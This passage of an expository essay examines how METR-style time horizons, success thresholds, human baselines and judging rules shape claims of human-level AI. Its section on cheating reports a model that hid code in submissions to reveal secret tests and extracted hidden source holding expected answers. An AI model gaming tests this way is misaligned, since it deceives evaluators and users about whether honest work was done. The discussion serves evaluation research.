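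As a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as if it took exactly eight. This reduced recent models' 50 per cent horizons by only 10 to 15 per cent. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so the long horizons can't be due only to a few tasks whose lengths were wildly overestimated.

Most of METR's changes lower the 50 per cent horizon, but accounting for the baseliners' failed attempts raises it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates the increase at 28 to 47 per cent. Applying that correction to the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table would bring the figure back to roughly 10 or 11 hours. This is only an illustration, because the two corrections may overlap.

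ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14 per cent. The change is modest because random errors partly cancel out across many tasks. A systematic error would not cancel out, so if METR's baseliners were all faster or slower than the intended group by about as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

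METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices in the analysis. It often estimates that task choice could change the horizon by about a factor of two in either direction, while most of the alternative analyses give results within the published intervals. A single horizon can therefore distinguish a system that can do ten-minute tasks from one that can do ten-hour tasks, but it can't establish whether a system has reached exactly eight hours.

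### When a tenfold increase is a small step

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that can become steeper or flatter as human time increases but can never go down:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log2(human time))

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is the same for all 26 systems, but each system has its own α. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of f from the data. The resulting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere.

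They also fitted a more detailed model based on item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from the candidates' right and wrong answers. In this model, each task has its own difficulty. Human time gives a first guess, but the task can be easier or harder than that, partly because of its family. The model also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs of the same task. With this model, they found the same flat region.

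Suppose that going from 2 to 30 minutes of human time lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.2. A system that succeeds on half of the two-minute tasks would then succeed on 45 per cent of the 30-minute ones. Raising its success rate on the 30-minute tasks by about five percentage points would extend its 50 per cent horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which would look like a fifteenfold jump on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian found a real example of this kind. Two systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes differed much less in performance, at every task length they checked, than other systems that were a similar distance apart on the chart.

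They tested whether their models predicted results better or merely fitted the existing data more closely. They divided the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth. Both models did better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from the results for all the systems combined.

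The improvement was largest for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of which date from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, all three models give nearly the same curves. The criticism therefore affects the interpretation of past progress more than it affects the latest horizon estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may have been estimating general ability on the task set, even where its figures were wrong as lengths of time. When they plotted each system's α from the second model, suitably rescaled, the result almost exactly matched METR's horizons. This helps with ranking systems, but not with a definition that depends on the units, such as "can do tasks that take people 30 minutes".

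The same problem could recur with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond the tasks in the current set. If difficulty stays flat between one week and one month of human time, a system could move from week-long to month-long tasks with little improvement. If it rises steeply over that range, progress on the chart could appear to stall while systems keep improving.

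### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

METR's curve describes how success falls with human time but doesn't explain why. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation, which Zhao summarises. Ord suggested that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task requires, however far it has got. A task would then be like a chain of equally risky steps in which any mistake is fatal. Success would fall like the amount of a radioactive substance, and each agent would have a half-life equal to its 50 per cent horizon:

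success rate = 2^(−human time ÷ half-life)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of the one-hour tasks, a quarter of the two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of the four-hour tasks.

Ord's model fitted METR's first results well. Later analyses used a more general formula, the Weibull curve, which raises human time ÷ half-life to a power κ. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, as Ord assumed, and appears to fall during the task if κ is less than 1. According to Zhao, Fergus Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis, writing that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and concluding that their risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

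The table compares the three curves for systems that all have a 50 per cent horizon of one hour:

| Human time | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, κ = 0.7 | METR's curve, β = 0.693 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 84% | 77% | 80% |
| 30 min | 71% | 65% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 11% |

The choice of curve hardly affects predictions for tasks near the time horizon, but it greatly changes them for much longer tasks. On eight-hour tasks, METR's curve predicts about 28 times as many successes as a constant failure rate does.

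In November 2026, Zhao argued that none of these curves can show whether the risk of failure rises or falls within a task, because they compare different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. For example, if half of all tasks have a half-life of four hours and the other half have a half-life of 15 minutes, with a constant failure rate in every task, the average success rate is 45 per cent at one hour and 36 per cent at two hours. A single constant rate that gave 45 per cent at one hour would give only 20 per cent at two. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the failure rate falls during a task.

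Zhao proves that this can happen with METR's curve. When β is 0.693 or less, the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, and the curve could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks in which the risk rises. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50 per cent horizon, so its curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk.

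Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If the risk is constant, two one-hour runs are together exactly as risky as one two-hour run. In the example with two kinds of task, both runs of a one-hour task succeed 36 per cent of the time, which is also the success rate of a single run at two hours. If the risk rose during a task, two fresh one-hour runs would both succeed more often than a single two-hour run, and if it fell, less often.

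Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no convincing evidence of a falling risk for any model. In the older data, the results pointed to a rising risk for the five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. The newer data were less clear. Three of the five leading models with enough data showed a rising risk when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, but none of the ten models did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

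These results assume, for instance, that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with task length, but the data can't confirm these assumptions. If a fault in the testing software makes several runs fail together, their results agree more often than those of independent runs would, and the risk wrongly appears to rise. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, although Zhao checked the proofs personally. The argument that the curves can't settle the question is better supported than the claim that the risk rises, because it follows from well-established results in survival analysis.

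Even if the finding of rising risk is correct, it might not describe what happens within a task. An agent's early mistakes might make later ones more likely, or a two-hour task might be more than twice as hard for AI as a one-hour task from the start. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would have to set the same task at several lengths and run each version repeatedly, for example by asking for only the first hour's work on a project, then the first two hours' and then the first four.

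## Setting the standard of success

A time-based definition has to specify how often the machine must succeed. It also has to specify who or what judges each attempt, because automated tests and expert reviewers often disagree.

The success rate a user needs depends largely on how easily failures can be caught. If a task takes a person an hour and checking the machine's result takes five minutes, a machine that succeeds half the time is already useful, because checking every result and redoing the failures takes 35 minutes per task on average. If checking takes 50 minutes, the machine must succeed more than 83 per cent of the time to save any time. If nobody can check the result and each mistake later takes 50 hours to fix, it must succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. METR also thinks that some tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify need a success rate of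 at least 98 per cent to be worth automating.

This arithmetic assumes that the machine's work is free and that the person never makes mistakes. If the person also gets 5 per cent of the uncheckable tasks wrong, the machine only has to succeed more than 93 per cent of the time. The right standard therefore depends on how reliable people are, but few definitions mention this.

### A 99 per cent standard

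A strict standard shortens the horizon drastically. In the earlier example of the logistic fit, a machine with a 50 per cent horizon of 60 minutes had a 99 per cent horizon of only 36 seconds, because odds of 99 to 1 required a task 99 times shorter. That was for a slope β of 0.693, and the result depends heavily on the slope:

| Required success rate | Horizon if β = 0.5 | Horizon if β = 0.693 | Horizon if β = 1 |
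|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| 80% | 9 min | 15 min | 23 min |
| 95% | 1 min | 3 min | 8 min |
| 99% | 6 s | 36 s | 2.5 min |
| 99.9% | 0.25 s | 3.6 s | 30 s |

Nobody can do a meaningful task in a quarter of a second. The bottom rows show what the formula gives, and a tester would need data from very short tasks to check it. In METR's 2025 task set, most one-step tasks took people 2 to 15 seconds, and most of the others took more than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits their ability to measure horizons in between, and the 36 seconds falls within it.

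METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. METR estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, but its whole set, covering all lengths, contains 228. A simple calculation suggests why so many are needed. A machine that succeeds on exactly 99 per cent of tasks has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 independent ones without a failure, so even a perfect score is only fairly strong evidence that a machine meets the standard. Running each task more often wouldn't make up for having too few, because runs of the same task tend to have the same result, and more runs wouldn't reveal other kinds of task that the machine would fail in actual use.

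The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If one task in 50 is broken or unfair, no machine can score above 98 per cent, and METR points out that every model's 99 per cent horizon would then be zero. The fitted curve can't reliably estimate horizons at high success rates either, because it has only two parameters. Better results on hard tasks can lower the 80 per cent horizon even if the machine does as well as before on easy ones.

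METR expects the true horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the ones it can measure. Kwa and colleagues found that 50 per cent horizons doubled every 207 days and 80 per cent horizons every 204. These similar rates are a reason to expect similar progress at 99 per cent, but they can't show that a particular machine has reached a 99 per cent horizon of one hour. If a contract requires that reliability, it is better to name a few tasks and test the machine on several hundred different examples of each.

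### Asking only for human reliability

People don't succeed 99 per cent of the time at hard tasks either. When Kwa and colleagues scored METR's baseliners in the same way as the machines, the baseliners' 50 per cent horizon was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues would have expected about eight hours, since METR paid the baseliners for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the same paper, so it had already passed the baseliners by this measure. A definition that required a 50 per cent success rate on eight-hour tasks would exclude the people who supplied the human times.

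*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post from early 2026, proposes replacing the fixed success rate with the rate people achieve on tasks of the same length, arguing that a fixed rate has no known connection to human performance. METR's fitted curve for its human baseliners gives a success rate of 22 per cent on 16-hour tasks. If the curve continues, they would succeed at about 7 per cent of tasks that take a working month of 167 hours. (The post gives 3 per cent, which fits a month of round-the-clock time.) Requiring a machine to succeed at half of these month-long tasks would set the standard far above human level.

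Many people will find 7 per cent implausible because employees regularly finish month-long projects. The post attributes this intuition to projects made up of many fairly straightforward parts. METR's longer tasks may be harder in ways other than length, and a month-long task on the same trend might be more like proving a difficult theorem. Nobody knows whether it would be, because METR's human data only cover tasks much shorter than a month.

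The proposed measure is the crossing point, the task length at which a system's reliability falls to that of the people it is compared with. To find it, a tester fits one curve to the machine's results and another to the people's, and works out where they meet. At the crossing point t*, both have the same log-odds of success, so α_machine − β_machine × log2 t* equals α_human − β_human × log2 t*. Rearranging gives:

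log2 t* = (α_machine − α_human) ÷ (β_machine − β_human)

As before, α is the log-odds on a one-minute task and β is the slope. In the usual case, the machine has a higher α and a steeper slope, so it is more reliable than people up to t* and less reliable beyond it. If the machine has a higher α and a shallower slope, the formula gives a t* of less than a minute, and the machine is more reliable than people on every longer task. t* alone doesn't show which curve is higher, so anyone using the formula also needs to check this.

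Suppose a machine has a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.693, while people have a horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.5. The machine's α is 0.693 × log2(120), or 4.79, and the people's α is 0.5 × log2(90), or 3.25. Dividing the difference of 1.54 by the difference in slopes, 0.193, gives 7.98, and 2^7.98 is about 253 minutes, or 4.2 hours.

| Human time | Machine succeeds | People succeed |
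|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 89% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 57% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 45% |
| 4.2 hours | 32% | 32% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 11% | 15% |

The machine's crossing point is more than twice its 50 per cent horizon, and at that length both the machine and the people fail about two-thirds of the time. The two curves are close together over a wide range, so a small error in either moves the crossing point a lot. If the people's horizon stays at 1.5 hours, the crossing point is 3 hours with a slope of 0.4 and nearly 13 hours with a slope of 0.6. On eight-hour tasks, a tester would need roughly 3,000 independent attempts by each side to reliably distinguish a 20 per cent success rate from 23 per cent. Kwa and colleagues had fewer than 600 human attempts across all their tasks of a minute or longer.

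### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

The post applies the formula to METR's data. The fitted values of α and β are 4.1 and 0.58 for GPT-5, and 2.55 and 0.39 for the baseliners. GPT-5's crossing point is 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours, although its 50 per cent horizon is only 137 minutes. The rounded values above give a crossing point of 286 minutes, so rounding alone changes the result by 17 minutes.

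The measure broke down for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's slope was about 0.40 and the people's was 0.38, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. The crossing point came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. At that length, the curves predict that both the model and the people would succeed only a few times in a million attempts.

The post's author warns against reading much into the figure. When a commenter asked for evidence that Claude was already a "supercoder", the author replied that the post hadn't claimed this. The author concluded that Claude had basically caught up with METR's existing baselines, which wouldn't make it better than software engineers with a proper incentive to finish.

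The same commenter suspected that Claude's extreme value came from surprisingly poor results on some tasks well below its supposed horizon. The post reports that Claude's α was a bit worse than earlier models', so it was less reliable on short tasks. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which can push the crossing point much further out. If they flattened the machine's slope in the worked case from 0.693 to 0.52, and its 50 per cent horizon stayed at two hours, the crossing point would jump from 4.2 hours to about 2,650 hours. Because failing easy tasks can improve a machine's result, the measure needs a second requirement, such as a minimum success rate on tasks under 15 minutes.

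The result depends even more on how good the people are. If they succeeded at 50 per cent of 16-hour tasks instead of 22 per cent, Claude's crossing point would fall to 35.9 minutes. That is slightly below the 39.4 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose crossing point against the real baseliners was only 440 minutes. The same test results could therefore put Claude ahead of people on tasks of any realistic length, or only on tasks shorter than about 36 minutes.

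### Can the baseliners' failures be trusted?

METR's researchers put little weight on the success rates they measured for humans. Kwa and colleagues consider the human baseliners' time horizon of 1.5 hours artificially low, because many failures seemed to result from the payment scheme, which encouraged people to give up early.

The crossing-point post accepts that the baselines are weak, but argues that a comparison with imperfect human data is still better than a threshold based on no human data. It also favors having METR collect better baselines, and suggests using somewhat stronger hypothetical ones until then. A fixed success rate would still be useful for someone who needs a certain level of reliability whether or not people achieve it.

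The author is right that a definition of *human-level* AI should compare a machine's success rate with people's. If people fail at most 16-hour tasks, a machine that fails equally often has matched them. But the author's own recalculation is the best argument against using the present data to draw a conclusion. A modest change in the assumed quality of the people changes the answer from 800,000 years to half an hour, and nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

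Better pay alone would not settle the matter, since people's reliability also depends on how much time they have. If everyone has to stop after the typical time for a task, about half of those who could eventually do it will fail. Most might succeed if they had a week. In another comment on the post, someone raises this difficulty by asking what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50 per cent chance at a year-long task, and whether the other half couldn't do it even in ten years. A definition that demands human reliability should therefore state a time limit for the people, for example "succeeds at least as often as experienced accountants who have up to twice the typical time".

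Comparing success rates at a few stated task lengths is also safer than calculating the task length at which the two rates cross. In the worked case, a tester could report that the machine succeeds on 67 per cent of one-hour tasks and people on 57 per cent, and that the rates at eight hours are too close to tell apart. This result is less striking than a single number of hours, but it doesn't depend on where two nearly parallel lines meet.

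### Passing the tests or satisfying an expert

All these success rates depend on someone being able to tell a success from a failure. For METR's tasks, a program scores the machine's work by running it and checking the result. Automatic scoring is cheap and consistent, but a program can check only what its author thought of and could express in code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real issues from two large open-source software projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38 per cent of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found that none was good enough to add to the project without changes.

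All four solutions in that group that had passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The choice of judge alone reduced the success rate from 38 per cent to zero. The issues don't seem to have been unusually hard, because 38 per cent is roughly what one would expect from the model's results on METR's other tasks of about this length.

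Zero is also misleading, though. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. An employer who wants to save labour might be pleased with a machine that does two-thirds of the job, but that machine fails every time under a definition that requires finished work. The estimates are rough because METR's staff, not the maintainers, made them. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than much other software.

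In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study with better judges. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI solutions to issues in SWE-bench Verified. The solutions came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and most had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

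The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and this time accepted only 68 per cent. A definition that required maintainers to accept 80 per cent of a machine's work would therefore set a standard that the human solutions did not meet. METR adjusts for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accept 34 per cent of the time scores 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half the solutions that passed the tests.

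Some rejections were about style, but in others the code broke something else or didn't fix the issue. When METR relaxed the standard and counted a solution as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were still about half their automatic ones.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Better instructions might have prevented many of the faults, and newer models might do better. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. A definition of human-level AI should therefore give the AI and the humans the same number of rounds of revision before anyone scores their work.

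Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects were written to check one particular change, so an equally good alternative can fail them. When METR's maintainers reviewed a small sample of solutions that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. In that sample, at least, bad work passed the tests much more often than good work failed them.

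A stricter judge can shorten a time horizon proportionally more than it lowers the success rate. Suppose a machine passes automatic tests on 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks, so its horizon is one hour. If experts reject half of the passing work at every length, the rates fall to 40, 25 and 10 per cent. Fitting a new curve to these results gives a horizon of about eight minutes, which is shorter than any task in the test.

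Even that comparison is not quite fair, because METR's baseliners only had to reach the same automatic target as the machines. If they had to satisfy an expert too, they would take longer and, like the machines, succeed less often. A one-hour task might take them ninety minutes. Anyone who adopts a stricter standard therefore has to time people again.

### What if the machine cheats?

A machine can also pass an automatic test by exploiting it. METR (2026) counts such reward hacks as cheating, along with the use of strategies that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

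How METR scored these attempts determined the result:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

If a definition required a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail under the first rule and pass under the other two. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That judgment makes the two higher values hard to believe.

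A machine's success rate on a task can depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a machine attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It succeeds twice and fails three times without cheating, and it cheats in the other five attempts. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if the tester excludes those attempts (two of the remaining five), and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success.

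Counting cheating as success measures how good the machine is at getting a high score, which is of no use to someone who wants the work done. Counting it as failure shows how often a user would get honest work, but it may understate what the machine can do, since a model that cheated might also have succeeded without cheating. Leaving the runs out means assuming that the machine would have succeeded as often on them as it did on the rest. It also removes data where they are scarcest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than a year of continuous work.

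Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible default for a definition of human-level AI, because an employee who copied the answer wouldn't have done the job. But the same rule should apply to people. METR scores a machine's forbidden shortcuts as failures but discards human attempts that used forbidden AI tools. This doesn't affect human times, which come only from successes, but it would make people look more reliable in a comparison of success rates. If ten people attempt a task and four succeed, four fail and two cheat, their success rate is 50 per cent if the cheating attempts are discarded and 40 per cent if they count as failures.

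METR also believes that the wording of the task and the agent's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A tester who finds many cheating runs can close the loophole, state the rule more plainly and run the task again, which gives better information than rescoring the old runs.

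## Comparing results at equal time

Many research and design tasks have no point at which the work is finished. If an engineer spends a day making a program faster, it might run twice as fast after two hours and three times as fast by the evening, and another week would probably improve it further. To measure human time on such tasks, a tester has to choose a pass mark, and a result just below the mark then counts the same as no result.

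In an equal-time comparison, the tester scores whatever each side has produced when the time runs out, so the comparison doesn't need a pass mark. The tester can draw a curve of score against time for each side by repeating the test with several time budgets, or by saving a copy of the work every hour and scoring the copies. Saving copies takes fewer runs, but the early copies can understate what a side could do with a shorter deadline, because someone given eight hours may spend the first two reading when they would have produced something by then if they had only two.

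*Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, offers a theoretical precedent. It proposes an "anytime" intelligence test, designed to work for very slow and very fast systems, living or artificial, and to be stopped at any moment. The subject interacts with a series of environments whose difficulty adapts to its performance. Extra time in this test mainly makes the estimate of the subject's intelligence more accurate, whereas on a curve of score against time it changes the score itself, because the subject is still working on the same task.

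### RE-Bench

METR published RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts at research engineering. It consists of seven machine-learning problems, each with a starting solution that the participant has to improve. According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the starting solution scores 0, and a reference solution that took an expert much longer than eight hours scores 1. METR recruited 61 experts from its staff's professional networks, its own job applicants and graduate students. They made 71 eight-hour attempts at problems in their own areas of expertise, and could use language models. Their average score after eight hours was 0.64.

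The AI agents of 2024 beat the experts when both had little time, but fell behind when both had more. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) cites this result and compares it with its own findings. With eight hours, leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh.

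Equal-time scores can also compare two machines. METR found that DeepSeek-V3 needed a budget of 16 hours to do roughly as well as o1 did with one hour, so o1 was about 16 times as fast at that level of quality. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's next model, R1, was comparable to a 28th-percentile expert when it had 16 hours per task.

The human side of the comparison has two weaknesses. First, METR asked the experts to get a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight. It acknowledges that this may have hurt their results at both points, because they had to balance quick gains against longer-term strategies. If so, the machines' early lead was probably smaller than it looked and the experts' later lead larger. Second, nobody worked on a problem for 16 or 32 hours. METR estimated those scores by taking the best result from two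 or four experts who had each worked for eight hours.

The machine's score also depends on which company hosts the model, because METR limits the agents' clock time and the same model can do more work in eight hours on a faster service. A report of an equal-time result should therefore name the host and the date of the test.

More recent systems do far better on the five of these problems that are in METR's time-horizon task set. Claude Opus 4.5 always succeeded on one and had success rates of 0, 25, 25 and 50 per cent on the other four, according to METR. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86 per cent of its runs on each of those four. The pass mark reflects what people achieve in about eight hours, so newer systems no longer lag at that point as the early models did. But a success rate doesn't show how a model's score rises from hour to hour, or whether people would overtake it if both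 had a week.

### PaperBench

OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) uses longer tasks. An agent receives a machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its results by writing its own code, without looking at the original. The 20 papers come from a leading 2024 conference, and Starace and colleagues estimate that reproducing each one would take a human expert at least several days.

Each paper has a detailed marking scheme, which OpenAI developed with one of the paper's authors. The schemes contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total, such as whether the code implements a method correctly or whether a result matches the paper. The final score is a weighted average, so a participant who writes good code but never gets it to run still gets some credit. A language model marks the attempts, because marking each one would take a person tens of hours. When Starace and colleagues compared the model with human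 markers, it was right on about 83 per cent of items.

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. The participants worked part-time on four of the papers, with three independent attempts at each, and could use AI assistants. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to three more weeks. The researchers ran o1 for 36 hours and graded its work as it stood after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours.

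The model took an early lead, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook the model after 24 hours. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent, against 26.6 per cent for o1. Across all 20 papers, o1 averaged 24.4 per cent with 12 hours and only slightly more, 26.0 per cent, with 36. Starace and colleagues suggest that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but couldn't work out how to improve it.

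The 24-hour figure is inexact. The human curve shows the best of three attempts, while o1's shows the average of three runs, which favors the humans. An average person might have overtaken o1 later, or not at all within 48 hours. The human hours also include time when a participant's computer was running experiments unattended. If ten of the 24 hours were overnight runs, the person worked for only 14.

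### When a machine stops early

Machines often leave much of their time budget unused. In PaperBench's main experiment, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, with a message that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then tried a setup in which models couldn't stop early and were told to work step by step. With the same 12-hour limit, o1's score rose from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0 to 16.1, which reversed their order.

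Newer agents behave the same way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave two agents large research projects, with separate budgets for time, outside computing and the text they could process. Both spent less than half of the money for running the model, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. In one run, the agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never revised its approach after that, although it originally had 110 hours left.

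The paper suggests that agents misjudge how much they can do in a few hours because they learned from data about people. An agent could edit its draft hundreds of times in that period but doesn't seem to recognise this. Some testers intervene, such as the developers of another benchmark, PostTrainBench, who told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

Whether to accept a machine's early result or make it keep working depends on the question. An employer who wants to know what the machine will produce by tomorrow morning without supervision should accept the early result. Someone who wants to know what the machine is capable of should make it continue. Finishing early is an advantage in a speed comparison if the work is good enough, but the machine gets no credit for unused hours in an equal-time comparison.

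### When the curves cross

In this invented example, a person and a machine work on the same design, and a judge marks each version out of 100.

| Hours worked | Machine's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 |
| 8 | 55 | 50 |
| 16 | 58 | 60 |
| 32 | 60 | 75 |

The machine leads after eight hours and the person leads after sixteen. If the scores rise steadily in between, they are equal at about 14 hours. Under a definition that requires the machine to match the person at equal time, the machine is therefore human-level with one working day each but not with two.

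The speed ratio can be read from the same table by asking how long each side takes to reach a given score, s:

speed ratio at s = person's time to reach s ÷ machine's time to reach s

| Score required | Person's time | Machine's time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 h | 1 h | 4 |
| 50 | 8 h | 4 h | 2 |
| 57 | about 14 h | about 14 h | 1 |
| 60 | 16 h | 32 h | 0.5 |
| 75 | 32 h | not within 32 h | none |

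The machine is four times as fast as the person at producing a rough design and half as fast at producing a good one. It may never produce an excellent one. No single ratio describes their relative speed, and an average would depend on which scores the tester included. A definition that requires a minimum speed ratio for open-ended work must also state the quality at which to measure that ratio.

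Comparing scores is less informative than comparing times. After one hour, the machine's score is six times the person's, but that doesn't make its design six times as good. If the judge had added 20 points to every score, the scores would have been 50 and 25, and the machine's only twice the person's. The crossing and the speed ratios would have stayed the same, because they depend only on when each reaches a given quality. The same caution applies to RE-Bench, where a score of zero is the quality of a starting solution that METR chose.

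### One long attempt or many short ones

A machine with 16 hours can spend them all on one solution, or start over every hour and submit the best of 16 solutions. METR used 30-minute runs for DeepSeek-V3, taking the best of two for a one-hour budget, the best of four for two hours, and so on. It used two-hour runs for o1. Different models did best with different run lengths, so eight-hour scores can come from very different ways of working.

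Repeated attempts help when the results vary. If each independent attempt has a chance p of reaching a given score, the chance that at least one of k attempts reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the machine in the table scores 10, 30, 50 or 70 in a one-hour attempt, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Its average is 30, as before. But 16 attempts have an 81 per cent chance of producing at least one 70, a score the machine didn't reach even in 32 hours of continuous work.

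The best of two attempts scores 41 on average, the best of four 52, of eight 60, of sixteen 66 and of thirty-two 69. The person, who works continuously, now overtakes the machine after about 24 hours instead of 14, although the machine has only divided its time differently and is no more capable. The Cognitive Revolution reports that multiple attempts also significantly improved the machines' results relative to people's on RE-Bench, though not to the level of the top experts.

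The crossing can disappear if the tester also takes the best of several people's attempts. Suppose different people score 30, 50 or 70 after eight hours, with equal probability. The best of two people averages 59 and the best of four averages 66. If the tester uses these as the human scores for 16 and 32 hours, as METR did with its experts, the machine stays ahead throughout, with scores of 66 and 69. But the person in the table scored 75 after 32 hours because they kept improving the same design, and the best of four separate eight-hour attempts doesn't measure that improvement.

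Choosing the best attempt also requires a way to recognise it. RE-Bench lets agents check their score on most problems while they work, but PaperBench doesn't show them the marking scheme. A machine that can't tell its good designs from its bad ones would have to pick one of its 16 at random, and would score 30 on average, the same as with a single attempt. A tester who uses the official marks to pick the best attempt is giving the machine help it wouldn't have at work.

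The best of many attempts can be a lucky guess. METR left one of the seven RE-Bench problems out of its DeepSeek-V3 test because models could do well on it by guessing good numbers, so repeated attempts would have given them an unfair advantage.

Short attempts can also run in parallel. Sixteen one-hour attempts use 16 hours of running time, but 16 copies of the machine can finish them in an hour. If only elapsed time counts, those copies could make 256 attempts in the 16 hours the person had. An equal-time comparison should therefore specify how many copies may run at once.

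### Contests with a fixed clock

Competitions for people already have time limits. The International Mathematical Olympiad has two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, but took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a newer system had solved five of that year's six problems within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI also announced a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest with two five-hour sessions.

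The time limit makes the 2025 results stronger than they would be if only the humans were timed, because a system that meets the limit can reach that score in the time people have.

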